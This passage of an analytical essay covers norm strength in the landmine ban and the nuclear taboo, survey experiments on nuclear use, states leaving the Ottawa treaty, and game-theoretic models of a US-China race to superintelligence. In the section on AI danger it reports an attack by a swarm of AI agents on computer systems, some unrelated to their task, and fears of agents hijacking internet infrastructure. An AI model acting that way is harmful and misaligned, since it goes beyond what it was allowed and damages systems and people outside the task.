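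The landmine ban was one of their examples. A state that neither made nor used mines could do little to make a ban work, but France and Britain both produced them, and their decision in 1997 to support the ban may have helped start the cascade. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997.

Governments that join in a cascade do so largely because they want to look legitimate and keep the esteem of their peers. These preferences are conditional, as in a social norm, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence of conviction. Finnemore and Sikkink called the last stage internalization, by which they meant mainly that people take the norm for granted. People may do so because they believe in it or because they have never had much reason to break it.

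### A taboo or a tradition

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain why nuclear powers have not used them against each other, but it explains less well why they have not used them against countries that could not strike back. Scholars have proposed two well-known explanations for that restraint.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) summarises Nina Tannenwald's argument that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons. In her account, revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a shared belief that any use of nuclear weapons is prohibited, which people came to hold without thinking about it. Some leaders absorbed this belief, while others feared that their publics would reject nuclear use as immoral. Tannenwald treats both as effects of the taboo, but only the leaders who absorbed the belief had internalized a moral norm.

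During the Korean War, many people in the Eisenhower administration believed that atomic weapons could halt China's counteroffensive. In Tannenwald's view, Eisenhower decided against them for deeply normative reasons, chiefly concern about how people at home and abroad would respond. If so, other people's convictions restrained him because he expected those people to act on them. His administration also seriously considered using the weapons to end the war, and people who hold a taboo in the strict sense would have refused to consider it.

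T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use." He argues that governments hold back because using nuclear weapons would damage their reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. They have kept plans for nuclear war throughout, so non-use is an established practice that they could still abandon. Paul's tradition is close to a convention sustained by concern for future payoffs, with some of the outside disapproval that supports a social norm.

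The two accounts predict different responses to a payoff shift. If leaders or voters hold a taboo, their willingness to use a nuclear weapon should not depend on how useful it would be. If they follow a tradition, they should become more willing as the military advantage grows, because a large enough advantage would outweigh the damage to reputation and the bad precedent.

### Making the bomb more useful

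Researchers can't vary the military payoff of a real nuclear strike, so they vary it in hypothetical scenarios. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda and varied how effective a nuclear weapon would be compared with a conventional one. Respondents were much more willing to use the nuclear weapon when it was better at destroying a critical target. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judged it mainly by its military usefulness.

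Someone with any moral aversion to using nuclear weapons should choose the conventional weapon when both work equally well. If support for nuclear use rises dramatically when the nuclear weapon works better, then many people's aversion was weak compared with that advantage.

People who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This is the reason Paul gives, and it depends on what people expect other states to do. Someone who came to believe that America's enemies would use nuclear weapons regardless, or would never use them, would no longer have this reason to object.

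Goddard and Larkin report that later work by the same researchers and Janina Dill found much the same in other scenarios and among the British, French and Israeli publics. Other things being equal, people preferred conventional weapons. They supported nuclear strikes that would be more effective, but their support fell as civilian deaths rose.

### Twenty thousand soldiers against an Iranian city

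American approval of the bombing of Hiroshima has fallen, which at first seems to show a growing taboo. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 85 per cent of Americans supported Truman's decision just after the war, compared with 45 per cent in 2015. An article for War on the Rocks reports a proportionally larger drop in the share who wished that Truman had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender, from 22.7 per cent in 1945 to 2.9 per cent in 2015.

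But people give up nothing when they condemn a decision someone else made seventy years ago. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, therefore put Americans in Truman's position in an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue the war with a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or it could try to end the war by attacking an Iranian city from the air, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians.

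| Strike on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| **Nuclear** | 2 million | 47.7% |
| **Conventional** | 100,000 | 67% |

Sagan and Valentino give the figure for the conventional strike in a later exchange, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and the two figures for nuclear strikes appear in the National Interest's account.

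Comparing the first and third rows separates an objection to nuclear weapons from an objection to killing civilians, because the same number of people die in both. About 44 per cent rejected the nuclear strike and 33 per cent the conventional one. If everyone who rejected the conventional strike would also have rejected the nuclear one, about three-quarters of those who rejected the nuclear strike would have rejected either kind, and only about 11 people in 100 objected specifically to the use of nuclear weapons.

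In the first two rows, the smaller strike would have killed five Iranian civilians for each American soldier it was meant to save, and the larger one a hundred. Support was only about 8 percentage points lower for the larger strike, so few people had a limit between five and a hundred. Nearly half were willing to go at least as far as a hundred, and most of the rest refused at five. Similarly, in the die-roll experiments, most people seemed either willing to lie for very little or unwilling to lie for any amount the researchers offered.

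About 59 per cent said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president ordered it. For the larger strike, that is 11 points more than the share who preferred it, so some people who would not have chosen to kill two million civilians would still have backed a president who did. If these answers are a good guide, a leader who holds back only for fear of the voters would face less restraint than the public's preferences suggest.

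*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) points out that, in the survey's scenario, the United States would eventually have won with or without the bomb. Using it would only have ended the war sooner, with fewer American deaths. The study reused this scenario, and a substantial share of respondents again supported nuclear use.

### Asking the question differently

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key part of the Iran study and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They surveyed 2,500 Americans, giving some the original wording and others altered versions to test whether law and ethics mattered. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports the results.

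With the original wording, 57 per cent leaned towards the strike. Support fell to 46 per cent when the researchers began by asking people about the ethics of attacking civilians, without suggesting an answer. When they instead asked people to say in their own words what they would do as president, only 34 per cent chose the strike. Nearly half rejected both options in the story and suggested withdrawing, negotiating or bombing only military targets, or said they would never have started the war.

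People who knew the law were also more restrained. Among those who wrongly thought that attacking civilians was legal, 72 per cent preferred the strike. Among those who knew it was a war crime, the share was lower but still large, at 45 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence, since people who care about civilians may be more likely to have learned the law.

The drop from 57 to 46 per cent is the more important result, because the researchers produced it by changing the order of the questions while the payoffs stayed the same. For about one person in nine, whether conscience outweighed the lives of American soldiers depended on whether they had just been reminded of it. UMass Amherst quoted Montgomery as saying, "Norms matter when they are invoked." If cabinets work similarly, having a lawyer in the room could make a considerable difference to what they decide.

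About 80 per cent of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly that it is always wrong to target civilians. Since 57 per cent leaned towards the strike when nobody had raised the subject, at least 37 per cent of Americans must be willing both to agree with the principle and to break it. They may be sincere, but "always" is easy to say in the abstract, and 20,000 soldiers' lives can outweigh their moral objection.

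Considering a strike also affected people's views of the law. In a related paper, Carpenter and Montgomery found that people who had just considered the Iranian scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people who answered the legal question first. Perhaps those who had chosen the strike wanted to believe that it was allowed. Even a brief, hypothetical temptation can apparently weaken people's idea of the rule as well as outweigh it.

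Carpenter and Montgomery think that the original study forced people to choose between two things they didn't want. In Duck of Minerva's *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (2019), Carpenter adds that in a real crisis, human rights groups and generals would invoke the Geneva Conventions. That is a good argument about what the public would say in a typical crisis. But when a rival has just made restraint much more damaging to a government, that government may have no attractive alternatives left, and the forced choice is then the better test. Advocates of the strike would also argue their case in public, and neither study included them.

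The replication also has limited bearing on the nuclear taboo, because it concerned saturation bombing and so tested people's objection to killing civilians, whatever the weapon. The closest comparison in the original study is the conventional strike, which 67 per cent preferred.

Support may depend heavily on the size of the gain. Sagan and colleagues later asked about a preventive attack on North Korea, a scenario in which Americans were not already dying in a ground war. By Carpenter's account, 77 per cent opposed killing civilians there with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

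### From the public to the people who decide

CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* notes that earlier research on the taboo concentrated on political leaders and historical cases, and that far less was known about ordinary citizens. The surveys filled that gap, but voters don't launch nuclear weapons, and a president might not answer as the public did. A president knows much more about the consequences and would be responsible for them.

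Some evidence comes from people who might have to carry out a nuclear strike. *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* (Carpenter, 2025) describes a 2024 survey that asked Americans with military training whether they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About half said they would obey, and over a third said they would refuse. Another 15 per cent chose to explain themselves, and most of those wrote that they would disobey, demand answers, desert or resign. When Carpenter's group repeated the question in June 2025, the share who would obey had fallen by 5 percentage points, although a crisis with Iran was under way.

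People who say they would refuse an order may not refuse when it comes, and the armed forces select and train crews to obey. But if a launch needs several people to cooperate, each can in effect veto it, so a conviction shared by a large minority of subordinates could restrain a leader who doesn't share it and can't easily replace them.

The best evidence about leaders themselves is historical. Goddard and Larkin cite Reid Pauly's research on Cold War wargames, in which officials played out imaginary crises. The players worried about retaliation, but also about gaining a reputation as warmongers. Goddard and Larkin also quote Mark Bell, who thinks there is still significant historical evidence that normative considerations influenced some decisions in which leaders might otherwise have been expected to consider or use nuclear weapons.

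The archives therefore count against the view that morality played no part, but they are less helpful for judging whether moral restraint would survive a change in payoffs. Leaders who worried about their reputation were worrying about other people's norms, so much of this evidence supports Paul's tradition at least as well as Tannenwald's taboo. And because nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, the records include only temptations that leaders resisted. We can learn from them that restraint survived the gains on offer in Korea, but not how large a gain would have overcome it.

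The surveys could also change the attitudes they measure. A leader who reads that 59 per cent of Americans would approve may stop fearing the voters, and voters who read it may decide that their own objections are unusual. Carpenter criticised the coverage of the surveys partly because people's views depend on what they think others believe. Kuran's hidden opponents of the Shah were also influenced by what they thought others believed, but here the belief that would spread could be mistaken.

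### Smaller and more accurate bombs

Armed forces have been interested in low-yield nuclear weapons since the 1950s, but guidance systems now make them much more precise. Such a weapon might destroy a command centre without destroying the city around it. This changes the payoffs by adding a military option that did not exist before. Goddard and Larkin argue that the usual debate between "rationalist" and "normative" explanations cannot predict the effect of this change, because each label covers several mechanisms that normally support restraint together but would respond differently to this weapon.

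| Why states hold back | What precise, low-yield weapons should do |
|---|---|
| **Cost:** a nuclear war would do unacceptable damage | Make use more likely, because there is less damage to fear |
| **Credibility:** the other side would really retaliate | Preserve non-use, because a threat to reply in kind is easier to believe |
| **Taboo:** using any nuclear weapon is wrong | Preserve non-use, because the weapon is still nuclear |
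| **Civilian immunity:** killing civilians is wrong | Make use more acceptable against military targets |
| **Contestation:** people argue about which norm applies | Depends on who wins the argument |

The first two mechanisms both come from deterrence theory but have opposite effects. Suppose an attack would gain a state 10, and the victim would retaliate with probability q and do damage D. The attacker is deterred if q × D is more than 10. With large bombs, D might be 1,000 and q only 2 per cent, because retaliating would mean suicide. The expected damage is then 20, so deterrence works. Critics of Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation worried about this low q, since the policy committed the United States to surrender or suicide in a crisis.

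Suppose that both sides have precise weapons and D falls to 40. If q rises to 60 per cent because a limited reply is no longer suicidal, the expected damage is 24 and deterrence is slightly stronger than before. If q rises only to 20 per cent, the expected damage is 8 and the attack becomes worthwhile. Strategists who want the United States to build these weapons expect q to rise a lot, while opponents worry more about the fall in D. In the interview *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard 2025), Goddard describes a third group, who think that even a small nuclear weapon will remain unusable as long as leaders fear escalation to full-scale war. For them, as for Schelling, the line between nuclear and conventional weapons matters more than the damage on either side of it.

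Greater accuracy also affects the two moral mechanisms differently. Someone with a taboo ignores the weapon's accuracy. For someone who objects to killing civilians, the moral cost m depends on how many would die, so a more accurate weapon lowers m while raising the military payoff. If a precise nuclear strike would kill fewer people than a long conventional battle, this objection could even become a reason to launch the strike. Moral restraint may therefore fail here even if people's moral convictions stay the same.

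The survey on Iran suggests which of these convictions is more common. If only about a quarter of the opposition to the nuclear strike came from its being nuclear, most people would not object to a nuclear weapon that killed few civilians. This inference rests on one scenario and one country's public, but it is consistent with the finding that support for nuclear strikes falls as civilian deaths rise.

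Goddard and Larkin put most emphasis on contestation, meaning argument over which norm applies, which survey researchers had largely ignored. People hold several norms that often contradict each other. An official can oppose a strike by citing the nuclear taboo or defend it as a way to reduce harm, and may choose whichever norm supports a policy already decided on. These arguments are most intense when a technology is new. A government that promotes precise weapons as compliant with the laws of war may strengthen the norm that protects civilians while weakening the one that sets nuclear weapons apart.

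This makes m partly a result of argument, so no one can measure it in advance and then compare it with the new payoff. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any outcome fits unless one can predict which coalitions are likely to win the argument.

### Russia's neighbours leave the landmine ban

The Ottawa treaty, in force since 1999, bans the use and production of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. More than 160 states joined, but Russia and the United States never did. No member left during the treaty's first 25 years.

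In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced that they would leave the landmine ban. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and all gave the worsening security situation as their reason. Finland had joined only in 2012. *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget* (Helsinki Times, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Petteri Orpo announced the decision on 1 April 2025, together with an extra €3 billion for defence.

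*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines why Finland gave up its mines and why it wanted them back. It attributes the reversal mainly to changed assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also cites political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demographic and economic circumstances.

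The treaty may have hastened the departures. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but if the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The clause is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they most want to, but it also means that a government that fears invasion can't wait to see whether one comes before withdrawing. The five left while they were at peace and had no immediate use for mines.

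Ukraine was already at war and could not leave in this way. Instead, it says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends. According to Global Rift, Canada, the United Nations and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow suspension. Their objection is a strong one, because mines are weapons of war and a ban that lapsed in wartime would protect hardly anybody. Yet Ukraine has not rejected the ban. It concedes that there is a rule when it claims an exception, and the others' protests sustain that rule.

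Sweden stayed in the treaty, although this somewhat weakens its defence. It interprets the treaty strictly, so its troops cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish anti-personnel mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). This creates legal risks for Swedes who serve with NATO's forward land forces. Norway, which has a short border with Russia in the far north, has also stayed in.

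Finland moved quickly to plan landmine purchases once they were permitted. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that it plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. Nordic Defence Sector dates full operational capability to the end of 2027, which would be before those mines are made. *Финляндия планирует нарастить арсенал противопехотных мин*, a short item by the Moscow broadcaster Говорит Москва, cites Politico for Finland's assurance that it will keep the mines in storage and not use them in peacetime.

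The purchases have met organised opposition. In October 2026, Overton warned in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) of civilian casualties and of damage to humanitarian protections that took decades to build. The same month, campaigners against the Finnish and Polish purchases wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers (Perttula, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*, 2026). By late November, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) described Europe as planning for anti-personnel mines again. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

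### Never internalized, conditional or outweighed

A convention with Russia cannot explain why these five states ever gave up mines. Russia stayed outside the treaty and kept its mines, so its neighbours had no reason to expect restraint from it. The change in payoffs was therefore in P − S, the loss from being the only side without the weapon, and had little to do with T.

Suppose that in 2012 going without mines reduced Finland's payoff by 1. Finland would go without them if its own moral objection to mines, m, and the disapproval it expected from others, r, added up to more than 1. If m + r was 2, it would join the treaty, stay in it and look fully committed. If the war in Ukraine then convinced its officers that the loss was 3, it would leave. Finland would behave the same way whether m was 2 and r was 0, m was 0 and r was 2, or both were positive and added up to 2.

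The norm against landmines was not a taboo in these five countries, because their governments weighed mines against other means of defence and chose mines. It had not reached Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage either, or a single war would hardly have reopened the question in all five at once. FOI's findings also suggest that Finland could accept the ban partly because mines had come to look dispensable, so its thirteen years of restraint are weak evidence of conviction. But that doesn't mean there was no conviction, since a moral penalty of 2 is real even though a loss of 3 outweighs it.

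The norm may instead have depended on what other treaty members did. When several respectable democracies leave together, each can expect less disapproval. If r was 1.5 for a state that left alone and 0.5 for one that left with others, a state with an m of 0.5 would leave alone only if mines were worth more than 2, but would leave with others once mines were worth more than 1. The near-simultaneous departures are consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that five governments watched the same war and drew the same lesson.

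Sweden helps to separate the two. It saw the same neighbours leave the treaty, and Finnish mines do not threaten it. If its restraint had depended mainly on what those neighbours did, that restraint should have begun to weaken. Instead, Sweden has kept to a strict interpretation that makes it harder to fight beside its closest partner. That counts against a purely conditional norm, at least in Sweden. But Sweden has no land border with Russia, so mines are less useful to it, and most members have stayed in the treaty, so it still has plenty of disapproval to fear. Its soldiers also face legal risks if they ignore the rule. Swedish officials could therefore be following the law without feeling strongly about mines.

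The evidence best fits the view that the norm had some force in all these countries, but that a larger material payoff outweighed it in the five most exposed to Russia. FOI gives most weight to changed assessments of the Russian threat, and departures follow exposure to Russia fairly closely, with Norway as a partial exception. The five also left openly and gave notice, and Finland has promised to keep its mines in storage in peacetime. Leaders who still had some moral qualms would act this way, but so would leaders who had none and cared about their country's reputation. Minutes of the cabinet discussions might show which motive they had.

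A better test will come if the danger from Russia recedes. If the loss from going without mines falls back to 1 and m + r is still 2, the five states should want to rejoin the ban. States that had left only because the others did would have less reason to rejoin, because each would be waiting for the others to do so first. By then Finland may own a million new mines, which it would have to destroy to rejoin.

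## The payoffs of restraint in AI and what could move them

Finland's officers could study the war in Ukraine to judge what they might lose by going without mines. Governments deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant thinking, have no comparable case to study. The United States and China have to guess at the payoffs, and people who guess differently disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

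### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence also count against it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a stag hunt. On a common view, by contrast, racing is each power's best choice whatever its rival does, because if only one stops, the other wins. Both therefore race even if both fear that the race will end in disaster.

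In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a numerical example. Suppose a country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence alone, 60 per cent if its rival builds it first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too, because finishing first lowers the risk and, if humanity survives, leads to a world the country prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and the country may well prefer to hold back too.

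Whether it does depends on how bad it thinks the rival's victory would be. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by one's own country 1, and a world led by the rival v. Suppose that if neither side rushes and humanity survives, the world is worth halfway between 1 and v, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. If the rival values the outcomes the same way from its own side, the payoffs are as follows.

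| Value of a world led by the rival (v) | Both restrain (R) | Rush alone (T) | Belief threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.675 | 0.5 | 46% |
| **0.2** | 0.54 | 0.5 | 84% |
| **0** | 0.45 | 0.5 | None is high enough |

The game is a stag hunt if v is above 1/9 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is below. So two governments could agree on all of Carlsmith's risks and still disagree about which game they are playing, if one of them thinks living under its rival would be hardly better than extinction.

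The 10 per cent figure matters just as much. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 30 per cent, p* in the first row would rise from 46 to 86 per cent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this payoff has changed. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

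### Four situations

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published a more detailed model in May. Two states each choose to race or to pause, which means halting temporarily to make development as safe as possible. Winning safely is worth 1. Four quantities determine the rest:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth.
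- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. Losing is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states if the winner loses control. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a winner that paused has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of researchers. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. An assumption of 15 per cent is therefore a reasonable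 judgement, but it doesn't follow from the surveys.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's capability. When σ is 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It will pause if its rival pauses, provided that

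C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races, provided that

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

For equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, called Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. In Trust, p*, the confidence each state needs that the other will pause, falls from 79 per cent when C is 2 to 48 per cent when C is 3 and 20 per cent when C is 5.

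| Two equal states | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Each pauses regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7)** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **More uncertainty (σ = 0.2)** | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The fourth situation, Subversion, requires a capability gap. The frontrunner, which is likely to win, pauses to avoid a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If C is 3 and the other values are those in the first row, then with no gap each state pauses only if it is at least 48 per cent confident that the other will. With a gap of 0.1, the frontrunner needs only 17 per cent confidence but the laggard needs 86 per cent. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. A growing lead can therefore end a convention of restraint while making the leader more willing to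 pause.

### What the model leaves out

In the equations, one state always wins, even if both pause. So σ measures luck in the race, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that pausing removes all risk. If a 10 per cent risk remained after a pause, as in Carlsmith's example, and racing still carried a 15 per cent risk, the first threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 6.

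The model treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party also has elections to win, and that more players would probably leave less room for a pause. In the United States, companies build the most advanced systems, so the government can keep its promise while a company breaks it. Rivals may not distinguish the company's actions from the government's. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

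Real governments can also choose something between racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding the option of continuing development with more attention to safety, and expect it to be rational in some narrow circumstances. Amodei's proposal is similar, since it would slow progress without stopping it. Each side would give up less in a slowdown than in a full pause, but a breach would be harder to define, because the limit is less clear than the line between some development and none.

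The most doubtful assumption is that both states face the same C and know it. Suppose A estimates C at 5 and B estimates it at 1. B will race whatever A does, so A will race too, though it would have paused if B had also estimated C at 5. Carlsmith makes a similar point about leaders who don't believe in the risk at all.

The American and Chinese governments may want different things from AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee on 16 April that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote in October that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER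 WINS AI, WINS!" If both sources are right about China, American leaders who assume China is racing may underestimate the chance of restraint and start the very race they are worried about.

The model also has only one round. In their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon include the returns that states earn on their investments before anyone reaches AGI. These returns give states a reason to proceed even if nobody ever wins. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) finds that adding risks that accumulate as development continues could create conditions for cooperation.

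### The American lead

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap in chips is much larger. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's lead in total computing power will shrink from roughly 200 times to 100 times.

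Governments could change this much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, it would give China more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Nobody knows what value of Δ fits a seven-month lead and a hundredfold advantage in chips. In the model with σ at 0.1, Trust is possible only while the lead is below about 0.13, slightly less than what racing adds to a state's capability. If capability is measured in months of progress, a seven-month lead allows a convention only if pausing would set a state back about eight months or more. A convention could survive a modest change in the gap in either direction. If the lead were too large for the laggard to close by racing hard, the convention would lose its basis, and the laggard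 would hold back only if fear of a catastrophe were enough on its own.

### Faster research

AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. Amodei wrote in September that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. Figures from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, are consistent with this. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (24 November 2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

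At that pace, a rival that stayed seven months behind would trail by about seven times as much on this measure as before. But the measure covers only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards.

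Faster progress also leaves less time to respond to a breach. In the earlier example, with T at 5 and δ at 0.6, restraint failed once a breach had more than a 4/9 chance of leaving the victim helpless. Patell and Guest raise the same problem for promises about AI. States hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which a power with a decisive advantage might no longer need. Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions can change once it has such power, so even a sincere promise may not reassure its rivals.

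A convention could survive faster progress if no single advance decided the contest. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks none will. He expects superintelligence to come in a long series of small steps, unevenly across fields, with many advantages taking years to become useful. That would keep W low and leave time for retaliation. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, so a government that expects a decisive advance may race even if none is possible.

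### More possible builders

Better training methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers' models to start at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

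backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since dangerous systems might soon need less computing power than inspectors watch for. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. McCandlish also said that computing power remains an important basis of AI research. The set of possible builders is probably growing, but developers with few chips are still at a disadvantage.

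More builders make restraint harder even if each is as trustworthy as before. With C at 2, p* for two equal states is 79 per cent, so a state will pause if it is 90 per cent sure that its only rival will too. If it has three rivals and is independently 90 per cent sure of each, the chance that all three pause is only 73 per cent, which is below that threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the payoffs would also change with more players. A convention could survive a few newcomers if the leading powers controlled the newcomers' supply of chips. But the leading powers would lose their reason to keep it if many groups could build a dangerous system unnoticed, because no agreement among the leaders would then prevent a catastrophe.

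### How dangerous leaders think it is

Roussel and colleagues think perceptions of C are rising, which would strengthen restraint. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and government actions such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Later polls also support this view. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post from August 2026, cites a Pew survey from February in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

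Incidents may be more persuasive than polls. Amodei says two things convinced him to call for a slowdown, one of which was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on computer systems, including some unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

But the government actions Roussel and colleagues cite are from 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration has since promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Public fear affects the game only if, in both countries, it changes what leaders believe or what voters will punish.

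In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it. If so, successful safety research could weaken restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, reducing the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent raises the C at which two equal states will pause together from 1.6 to 2.9. A higher threshold is harmless if the risk has really fallen. If only one side believes it has, or both wrongly believe it has, the convention loses its basis while the danger remains.

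### Could anyone see a breach?

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* stated that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Even invited inspectors can't tell the public everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the outside evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

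Some of this secrecy is beginning to lift. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. Developers could evade a limit based on perplexity, however. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never used the letter Z could presumably still be very capable, yet it would score badly on ordinary text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss improvements made there.

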